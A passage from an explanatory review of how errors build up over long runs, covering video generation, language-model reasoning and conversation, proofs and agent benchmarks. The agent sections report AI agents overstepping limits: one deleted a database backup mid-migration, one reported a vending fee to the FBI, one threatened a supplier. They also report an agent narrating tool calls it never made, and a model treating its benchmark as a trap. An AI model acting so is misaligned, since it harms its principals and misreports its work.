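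Guo and colleagues' method, Resampling Forcing, starts from real footage. It adds noise to each frame and has the model fill in the lost detail, with each frame depending on the imperfect frames before it. It then trains the model to predict the real next frame from this damaged history. The damage has to be moderate, because with too little the model keeps copying errors, and with too much it learns to ignore the history and the content drifts.

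Guo and colleagues compared three ways of damaging the history. Visual quality was 61.9 with plain random noise, 62.5 with errors that the model made on each frame separately, and 64.3 with errors that it passed on from frame to frame. The full method scored 64.7, 64.0 and 64.0 over the three parts of a 15-second video, which was lower than Self Forcing at the start and higher at the end. But it was trained on 15-second videos and Self Forcing only on five-second ones, so we can't tell from these scores which method keeps its quality better beyond its training length.

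The same comparison included LongLive, whose training also uses long rollouts. Its visual quality stayed at about 67 throughout, but a video can be incoherent without visible drift. In LongLive's video of someone pouring milk, the level in the glass rose and then fell while the milk was still flowing. Guo and colleagues blame the larger model that LongLive learned from, because that model sees future frames as well as past ones.

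BAgger adapts DAgger, in which an expert shows a learner how to recover from its mistakes. No expert can supply the video frames that would lead smoothly from a degraded picture back to a good one, so Po and colleagues used drifting videos played backwards, which start degraded and end at a real frame. In each round they generated 27,000 drifting videos, reversed them, added "in reverse" to the prompts and trained on them together with 55,000 real clips.

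The first round increased image drift from 7.3 to 11.8 because the model overcorrected and its colors became too weak. Drift fell to 5.9 after the second round and 3.6 after the third. Po and colleagues say artifacts can still appear in very long videos, as three rounds may not cover every way a video can go wrong.

Clean Forcing leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, about 0.4% of the model's size. The add-on learns to make the model predict from a flawed history what it would have predicted from a clean one. Training then continues on videos made with the add-on active, so that the add-on also learns from the errors that remain. The clean examples can be the model's own five-second clips, so the method doesn't need real footage. The whole process takes about a day on one chip.

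Wang and colleagues ran these systems on the same 128 prompts:

| System | Drift over 50 seconds | Motion score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | +11.3 | 30 |
| With noise added to the history | +12.1 | 32 |
| With history guidance | +20.6 | 1 |
| Self Forcing | +1.1 | 40 |
| SkyReels-V2 | +1.0 | 51 |
| Clean Forcing, no real footage | +1.7 | 48 |
| Clean Forcing, 40 real clips | −0.2 | 49 |

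BAgger isn't in the table because its published figures come from different prompts. SkyReels-V2 uses Diffusion Forcing, which trains on noisy histories, and it hardly drifts. This is some evidence that noisy histories help, but SkyReels-V2 was also trained at a much larger scale and generates video in five-second segments, so it has far fewer joins where errors can enter.

People who compared the last ten seconds of pairs of videos mostly agreed with the automatic scores. They preferred Clean Forcing (with real clips) to the uncorrected model in 93% of judgments and to Self Forcing in 84%. They had no clear preference between Clean Forcing and SkyReels-V2.

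The method also worked on a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, where drift fell from +15.7 to +1.0. But it made Self Forcing's model much worse, raising drift from +1.1 to +8.3. That model had little consistent error left to correct, so even small mistakes by the add-on could outweigh the benefit. An add-on trained for one model also loses much of its effect on another, so each model needs its own.

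Gradual loss of picture quality over 50 seconds now looks fairly tractable, at least for models of this kind. Apart from SkyReels-V2, the methods that clearly reduced it all exposed the model to its own errors during training, as the exposure bias explanation would predict.

### Does the model's internal representation collapse?

*Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* proposes a sign of drift inside the network. Each layer represents the video as a table of numbers. The layer can hold more distinct information when the table's rows differ from each other in many independent ways than when they nearly all vary along one line.

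The *effective rank* of the table is roughly the number of independent directions in use. It equals exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total strength and a direction's strength is its singular value. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the strength and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

The model trained on 18,000 Minecraft recordings of 1,200 frames each, in a single pass. In the tests, it received 100 real frames and generated the next 1,100, with a history of at most 20 frames. Twenty frames is only about a second of play, so the study concerns drift and provides little evidence about forgetting.

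In the example shown, the effective rank of a middle layer dropped sharply at about the frame where the picture fell apart. Three standard measures of image similarity did not consistently identify that frame. In an early version of the model, saved at step 4,000 of a 40,000-step training run, the picture and the rank both stayed stable.

More training data didn't help. Effective rank was highest after the model had seen about 10% of the data and declined at every later checkpoint, and it also fell sooner during long videos. The study concludes that collecting more footage won't fix drift. It doesn't test larger models, and its conclusion about data is doubtful because the model saw each recording once, so more data always meant longer training. Separating the two effects would require training models for the same number of steps on datasets of different sizes.

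The quality scores don't follow the effective rank very closely either. The ordinary model's imaging quality was 46.2 after 4,000 training steps, 33.8 after 8,000, 39.5 after 12,000 and 44.4 after 16,000. It fell and then mostly recovered, while the effective rank kept falling. The 8,000-step version had the worst score of the four but one of the highest ranks.

Wang and colleagues' results on training and model size are slightly different. When they extended the step that adapts their model to chunk-by-chunk generation from 4,000 to 20,000 training steps on the same clips, image quality improved, but drift remained substantial. Their 14-billion-parameter model drifted more than the small one before correction (+15.7 against +11.3), but on only 32 prompts, and its training for chunk-by-chunk generation was just as light. Neither study suggests that scale alone removes drift, but neither tests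 this properly.

The proposed remedy is to add a penalty during training that keeps the internal representation spread out. Two versions worked well:

| Training method, after 16,000 steps | Aesthetic quality | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Diffusion Forcing | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Penalty for departing from an even, bell-shaped spread (SigReg) | 55.6 | 69.5 |
| Penalty for uneven spacing (Uniformity) | 53.8 | 72.1 |
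| Penalty for low effective rank itself | 37.1 | 37.5 |

These are large gains, and the best figure for each measure comes from a different version. The last row counts against the theory that low effective rank causes the collapse, because training the model to keep rank high did slightly worse than doing nothing. Perhaps the network can raise its rank with useless variation, which would make rank a poor target if what matters is the quality of the representation. Or the fall in rank may be a symptom of the collapse, since a blank screen has less to represent.

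The study's explanation is that the model learns a shortcut. Neighboring frames are usually similar, so copying the last frame works well in training and reduces what the network needs to represent. That would fit with a model that copies errors forward, but the study didn't test this explanation and leaves the nature of the shortcut open. For now, effective rank is probably more useful for detecting a problem than for explaining it.

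### How long do generated worlds last?

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a user can walk around in. They have to respond to the user at every moment, so they can't generate a scene in advance. Genie 2, from late 2024, retained what a place looked like for only about 10 seconds after it went out of view, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025).

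The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* reports that Genie 3, from August 2025, uses up to a minute of earlier material to generate each frame, and that its worlds stay consistent for "multiple minutes". NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* similarly describes consistency "for minutes of continuous interaction". People often say that Genie 3 lasts one minute and Genie 4, from October 2026, about two, but the figure for Genie 3 seems to confuse the amount of earlier material it uses with how long its worlds stay consistent.

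In January 2026, Google opened a prototype based on Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). The prototype reportedly capped each world at 60 seconds. The cap could reflect the cost of running the model as much as any loss of coherence.

The two-minute figure for Genie 4 could likewise be the length of the model's memory, a session limit or the time before a scene visibly decays. If it is memory, it is twice Genie 3's. If it is the time before decay, it may be no improvement at all. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* promises photorealistic worlds that users can explore and shape in real time, but that doesn't show which of the three the figure measures. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that only selected testers have access, so few outsiders can check. Calculating a growth rate from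 "one minute" and "two minutes" would be a mistake until we know that they measure the same thing.

According to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026), Google's Gemini language models run in the background of Genie 4 and help keep its simulation from drifting or contradicting itself. Longer sessions still show noticeable artifacts. Any figure for how long Genie 4 stays coherent therefore describes the video model and the Gemini models together, much as an agent's results depend on its harness.

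Claims of hour-long or "infinite" video need even more care. A model with a rolling history has no built-in limit on length, so it can run for an hour, which is 4,800 steps at 0.75 seconds per chunk. Huang and colleagues say their method allows endless generation in principle, but they also report that quality declines when videos run well past the training length. The tests described above run for 15 to 60 seconds, and Li and colleagues' longer ones run for about four minutes.

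An hour of video is easiest to generate when little happens in it. A model with a five-second memory could show waves on a beach all afternoon, and a model that keeps its opening frames in memory will tend to generate later frames that resemble them. Drift scores based on image quality can't distinguish such uneventful video from an hour with a story.

Wang and colleagues checked their own videos for this problem by comparing the openings with the endings. Settings of their method with less drift generally produced endings that looked more like the openings. But the method did more than hold the scene still. In the half of the videos that moved furthest from their openings, drift was only +2.2 without real footage and −0.1 with it, compared with +11.3 for the uncorrected model.

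Even this comparison could miss a video that loops, if the ending falls at a different point in the loop from the opening. A convincing hour-long test would compare many points along the video and include something the model has to remember, such as a room that the camera leaves and returns to 40 minutes later. Without the memory test, an hour of clean footage shows that the picture doesn't collapse, but is very little evidence of whether the model can keep track of a scene.

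## What goes wrong when a language model writes or reasons for longer?

A long text seldom degrades as visibly as a long video. The sentences stay grammatical and the tone stays steady, so the errors are usually wrong numbers or contradictions, which readers have to look closely to find. Researchers can still replace a flawed history with a clean one, as they did with video, and check whether the next step improves.

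### The early case for exposure bias

Neural language models of the 2010s often repeated themselves or drifted off topic, and from 2015 on many researchers blamed exposure bias. Sinha and colleagues point to a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues to train language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the quality of the text it generates. As with DAgger, the model is exposed to its own mistakes during training.

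If exposure bias builds up, text should get worse the longer a model has been working from its own output. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports tests of this, and the prediction mostly failed. The mismatch between training and use lowered quality slightly, but the loss didn't grow with the length of the text so far. The models tended to recover after a flawed passage, and human judges saw the same pattern. However, the tests measured the quality, diversity and consistency of the writing, and a model can recover from a clumsy phrase more easily than from a wrong number that later sentences depend on.

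The effect may also depend on what the model generates. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) describes a model that generates financial market messages instead of prose. The gap between the statistics of its messages and those of real ones grew 3.1-fold over a rollout, while the gap between two sets of real messages didn't grow. More training on real data didn't help. Adversarial training, in which a second network typically learns to tell generated data from real data, cut the growth by 26%.

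### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues removed the planning from a long task to test whether models fail because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it receives a word and has to look up the number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the right answers to "apple", "chair", "apple" are 12, 7 and 19.

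The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made one in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

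Sinha and colleagues found that when models kept a running total, their accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the fall in accuracy means the models made new mistakes more often.

This drop in accuracy could be because the input was getting longer or because it contained more errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the history themselves, making a chosen share of the model's "previous answers" wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, which is the effect of a longer input. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

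Making the model bigger fixed only the first problem. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was clean, but they still did worse with more planted errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals also gives the model a pattern to continue, and larger models are better at continuing patterns.

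The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with a "thinking" mode, in which they write out their working before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference: reinforcement learning favors success at the task over the most likely continuation, and the software deletes the working from earlier turns.

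The models' written reasoning also didn't refer back to their earlier answers. They didn't need to, because all the words are still in the input and a model can recompute the total from scratch. It is less clear that thinking would help if an earlier answer were the only record of the task's current state.

Other remedies had mixed results. Asking the Gemma models to recheck their previous total helped at first but used up the context window, while the Qwen thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors as they rechecked. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn barely helped. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works because the task requires only the latest total.

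Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With thinking, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are 2025 models, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

This evidence is limited partly because the planted histories had no outside world in which an error could persist, as *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out.

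### Old errors, new errors and long inputs

An old error can also persist without causing new ones, as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows with a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, the model gets a record with a code and two numbers. It has to write how many records it has seen so far and add the two numbers, or flag the record if the code has come up before. The main tests used Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off.

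The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one line of its history, at about step 100, to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. The model was still correctly adding one each time, so Sinha and colleagues' measure would have found no new errors, even though every count was wrong. When each message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps.

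The model did get worse at recognizing repeated codes, with the hazard rate rising from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it, but the later questions were also harder. When a code had first appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The extra errors came from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which can't occur near the start, and from new codes that the model wrongly flagged as old. It made 39 of these false alarms in the second half and one in the first, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse with the new ones. A rising hazard rate is therefore weak evidence that errors cause further errors, unless the steps stay equally hard.

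Irrelevant text did more damage. When Serval put a block of it before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs, although the additions were not measurably worse. A list of the codes already seen, meant to help, halved the hazard rate for repeated codes but also made the counter fail in every run. As in Zhao's arithmetic chains, more text in the input was enough to cause these failures without an earlier counting error, and the resulting error then usually persisted.

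The natural remedy is to keep the input short. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes having a model summarize its work as it goes and training it to match its own behavior on short inputs. This should help with long inputs, but a wrong count in the summary would persist, as it did in Serval's runs.

### Getting lost in conversation

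In a conversation, the model often has to start before it has all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code or solving math problems, into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

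Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, using another model as the user, who gave the instruction in pieces over several messages. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries. The rewording needed to split the instruction explains little of the drop, because models that got all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance.

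Most of the loss was in reliability. A model's score in its better runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its better and worse runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing information with assumptions, and then rely on that answer even after receiving the information.

Here an early error spoils later steps, but the damage doesn't seem to grow with the number of messages. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages reduced reliability about as much as splitting it into eight. If errors compounded from turn to turn, eight messages should have reduced it much more.

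When the user repeated all the facts in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, still below the 91% it scored when it got the same facts in one message with no earlier conversation. The remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier exchange, although this test can't separate the effect of the wrong answers in that exchange from the effect of its length.

Reasoning models did no better than the others, which seems to conflict with what Sinha and colleagues found. Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model then confuses with the user's requirements. A model that can recompute a total can ignore a wrong one, but it may mistake its own assumption from three messages ago for something the user asked for.

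Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the root cause is that models misinterpret what the user wants, not that they lack ability. Training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to an instruction split across several messages as they would to the same instruction in one message. The models then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. Getting lost therefore looks more like a learned behaviour than a fixed limit on how long a model can stay coherent.

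### Contradictions in long stories

Stories are a better test of length because the model writes the whole text from a single prompt. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for contradictions, such as a character whose name changes.

GPT-5 averaged 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, or about one in every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.52 per 10,000 words and MiniMax-M1 averaged 3.4. The true rates are probably higher, because the checker found 550 of 1,000 contradictions planted in 200 test stories. Two professional novelists found 171, so a story that seems consistent to a human reader may not be.

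The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to story length. This counts against compounding, because if one contradiction made others more likely, long stories should have had disproportionately many. The positions of the contradictions also suggest forgetting more than drift, which would put more of them near the end. For most of the types the study tracked, the average contradiction came 34–49% of the way through the story and conflicted with a fact from the first quarter.

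This evidence has some weaknesses. It compares different stories, whose lengths the models partly chose, and the correlation with length was much weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48) than for DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.97). The checker is a language model, and if it misses more contradictions when the contradicting passages are far apart, a rise in contradictions per word in long stories could go undetected. But *ConWriter* (2026) also reports no reliable rise, and some models had fewer contradictions per word in stories four times as long. We can't infer much from these results about novels, which can be ten times longer than the stories in the benchmark.

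In two Qwen models, next-token entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was 12–19% higher in the contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. This fits Arbuzov and colleagues' idea that most of the risk of error comes from a few difficult tokens. Software could therefore use the model's uncertainty to decide which passages to check.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model with an ordinary error rate can complete an extremely long task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Models that try to write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63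 moves.

Their system, MAKER, handles each move separately:

1. A new call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without thinking, gets the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It returns the next move and the position that results.
2. The software throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format.
3. It repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and passes that position on to the next step.

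The system made every move correctly. To see why voting helps so much, suppose that each reply is right with probability p and, as the worst case, that all the wrong replies agree. The first answer to lead by k votes is then right with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). If p is 99.9% and k is 3, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so the system has a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error. Without voting, we would expect about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of four votes instead of three would allow a task about a thousand times longer at the same chance of success.

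The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true here. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sample steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But one step of the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted replies helped mainly by removing some of the cases where several replies got the same step wrong.

Voting helped little in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, probably because every vote came from a model reading the same long history, including its errors. Each call in MAKER instead starts with a short, fresh input. The error rate per step also stayed roughly constant when Meyerson and colleagues added disks, unlike in Zhao's chains.

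This is a clear counterexample to the claim that small errors must ruin a long run, but much weaker evidence that a model could manage a long project. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and a short computer program could solve the same puzzle. The method also works only if the position is short enough to pass on in full and the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

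### Proofs that a computer checks

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the proof was complete on October 18, and a version in Lean followed the next day. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, so the rest of the proof can't rest on a faulty step. Earlier that month, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI had released many other results with Lean versions.

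A proof like this is a long chain of dependent steps with no errors, which autoregressive models should almost never produce if LeCun's argument is right. But his formula describes a model writing without outside help. A finished proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed before it, so we can't infer the model's error rate from it.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. For one set of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that this means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The check also doesn't cover anything outside those statements. In December 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether a certain kind of sphere is unique. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*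 (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one counterexample, while the accompanying papers also state that infinitely many exist.

### What checking requires

A check doesn't make the model more accurate, but it limits how much work an error can spoil. Suppose a task has 500 steps, each right 99% of the time, and the model goes back to the last checked point whenever a check fails:

| When the check happens | Average number of steps to finish |
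|---|---|
| Only at the end | 76,000 |
| Every 50 steps | 830 |
| After every step | 505 |

This works only if someone can say what counts as a correct intermediate result. That is easy for a line of a proof or a position in a puzzle, but much harder for the first half of a novel, where a contradiction may be a deliberate clue.

The check also has to catch nearly all the errors. The story checker found 55% of planted contradictions. Even if a model repaired every contradiction the checker found, the average length of story without a contradiction would grow only by a factor of about 2.2.

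Going back has to be possible too. A model can delete a bad paragraph, but an agent can't unsend an email.

Even a perfect check that each step is correct doesn't show that the step is useful. A model can prove one true lemma after another without getting any closer to the theorem, and a proof checker such as Lean will accept them all. On a long problem, the model still has to choose a direction and notice when it isn't working.

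## What goes wrong when an agent works for longer?

Feedback from the outside world can correct an agent's mistakes, but the effects of those mistakes remain. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was moving a database and deleted the backup before finishing the copy, so there was no backup to restore when the move failed.

Retrying can also do harm. Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner, note that an agent restarted from a saved point may repeat actions it has already carried out, including payments. Ordinary software gives each request a fixed identifier so that the receiving system can discard duplicates. A language model writes each request afresh, so the second version may differ from the first and be accepted as a new request.

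### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent a long job in which every step is easy. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines how much customers buy. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The agent's context includes only the latest 30,000 tokens, but the agent can save notes and search them later.

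Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one good run and four that failed within a few days.

Most of the bad runs began when the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. The attempt returned an error. Checking again later would have solved the problem, but the agents usually looked for another explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the business as failed, tried to close it, and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls instead of making them.

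A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped working on the task early on, but hundreds of messages later it picked out the date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down because their context window had filled up. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day on which sales stopped and the average day on which the 30,000-token window filled. That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 although its window didn't fill until day 111. For the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even this doesn't show that a full window causes breakdowns, because a model that does less each day will take longer both to fill its window and to stop selling.

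The results for individual models are better evidence. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled. When Backlund and Petersson varied the size of GPT-4o mini's window between 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with larger windows. So full windows don't explain the breakdowns, though long inputs may have contributed to them.

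### What the scores measure now

Those scores come from a version of the benchmark that Andon Labs has since replaced with a harder one, described in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt, and a full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than before, and its score is its bank balance at the end.

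Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages, as of September:

| Model | Balance at the end of the year, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. They also find good prices, by haggling or by looking for better suppliers. The benchmark therefore seems to measure business skill more than it used to, and coherence less. An agent can keep track of what it is doing and still fall far short of what a strong human strategy could earn. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that such a strategy could earn about $63,000, or four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

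Claude Fable 5.2 consistently followed a poor strategy when it ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. It came 12th, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model had apparently read the paper on the original benchmark, since it recalled how the simulation sets demand for each product. It thought a supplier's closure was a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It also placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices.

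Andon Labs reports that the record score has risen by about $822 a month. We can't use this to calculate how fast coherent length is growing, because every full run has the same length and only the earnings change.

### Startups and hidden rules

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has agents run a startup for a simulated year, over hundreds of turns. The agent starts with $200,000, manages employees and chooses which contracts to accept, while its payroll grows and some clients try to exploit it. In April 2026, only three of 12 models reliably finished with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, and GLM-5, which cost an eleventh as much to run, averaged $1.21 million.

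The *YC-Bench* conference abstract attributes 47% of bankruptcies to agents failing to spot bad clients. Agents also took on too many jobs at once. The YC-Bench scores probably understate what current models can do, since Claude Opus 4.6 earns about half as much as GPT-6 Astra on Vending-Bench 2.

In YC-Bench, a bad client costs money for months, so one poor decision can spoil a run even if it causes no further errors of judgment. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) extends the idea to 500 simulated days. The strongest agents write code to forecast customer losses and future cash, but still struggle to combine planning, information gathering and adaptation.

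In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues test agents on exploration instead of business. The agents must discover the hidden rules of three simulated environments, and in the longest setting they make more than 400 tool calls on average. Human participants scored much higher than the agents. Luo and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the agents' basic abilities and to "in-context locking", which seems to mean that an agent gets stuck on its earlier ideas.

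### Steady decline or sudden derailment?

*AutoVend* (2026) notes that a final result alone is little help in explaining why an agent succeeded or failed. For example, the average score could fall as runs get longer because all runs gradually get worse, or because runs go well until they suddenly collapse.

Under a constant hazard, each agent works normally until it suddenly fails, and only the average over many runs declines smoothly. In long videos, by contrast, a single rollout loses quality gradually. So the derailed Vending-Bench runs are evidence against a constant hazard only if the timing of the derailments doesn't fit one.

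Many agents derailed at an early delivery. An agent that has learned how deliveries work no longer faces that danger, so its hazard should fall. But the older models also did less as time went on, and all of them used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days. Neither pattern fits a constant hazard very well.

In the HORIZON benchmark, Wang, Bai and colleagues lengthen tasks in stages to find where agents fail. The benchmark includes more than 3,100 runs across websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers lengthen operating system and database tasks by adding steps the agent can't skip, such as permission checks, and website and robot tasks by joining several separate tasks into one.

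The published curves are for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came early in web and robot tasks, and later in operating system and database tasks. If the chance of failure were the same at every step, and each stage added the same number of steps, the biggest losses would instead come at the start.

However, the curves plot success against stages rather than steps. If each stage doubled the number of steps, an agent with a half-life of 16 steps would succeed 96%, 92%, 84%, 71%, 50%, 25% and 6% of the time as the task grew from 1 step to 64. This looks like a sharp drop even though the agent's failure rate per step is constant. HORIZON's stages seem to grow more slowly than this, so the choice of axis probably isn't the whole explanation, but ruling it out would require plotting success against steps. The joined tasks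 on websites and with robots also don't need to depend on each other. A sharp drop there may mean that agents have trouble keeping track of several jobs at once, even if their errors don't compound.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgetting become the main problems in long tasks. They had a language model sort the failures into seven types. Memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together made up 27.5% of the failures, and the rest arose while the agent was planning, acting or reading its surroundings. Two human experts who sorted 40 of the runs had an agreement score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the exact shares don't mean much.

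### Ten models at four task lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need, and ran each model three times per task in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler harness, the success rates were:

| Human working time | Average of ten models | DeepSeek V3 |
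|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 84.8% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% | 79.8% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would with a constant error rate per step, but the conclusion reverses when task length is measured in human working time. Assuming a constant rate, they predict that Qwen3 30B will succeed on 33% of tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and it succeeded on 22.2%. Their prediction treats these tasks as about four times as long as the shortest ones, but the difference in human working time is much greater. If DeepSeek V3 had a constant failure rate per minute and succeeded 92.9% of the time at five minutes, it would succeed about 17% of the time at two hours. It actually succeeded on 79.8% of tasks of two hours or longer.

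The choice of unit matters this much because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person equally long need 15 to 25. Khanal and colleagues also scored agents with partial credit for completed subtasks. The average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

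On the longest tasks, 25% of GLM-4.5 Air's runs ended before it completed the first subtask, compared with 1% on the shortest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. It seems at least as likely that the longer tasks were harder from the start, as Zhao found with chains of arithmetic.

Khanal and colleagues also report how often agents had a "meltdown", meaning a lapse into incoherent behavior. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate, at 19% on the longest tasks, followed by MiniMax M2.5 at 13%. Weaker models almost never had meltdowns, although they failed more often. The researchers suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies and sometimes lose control of them.

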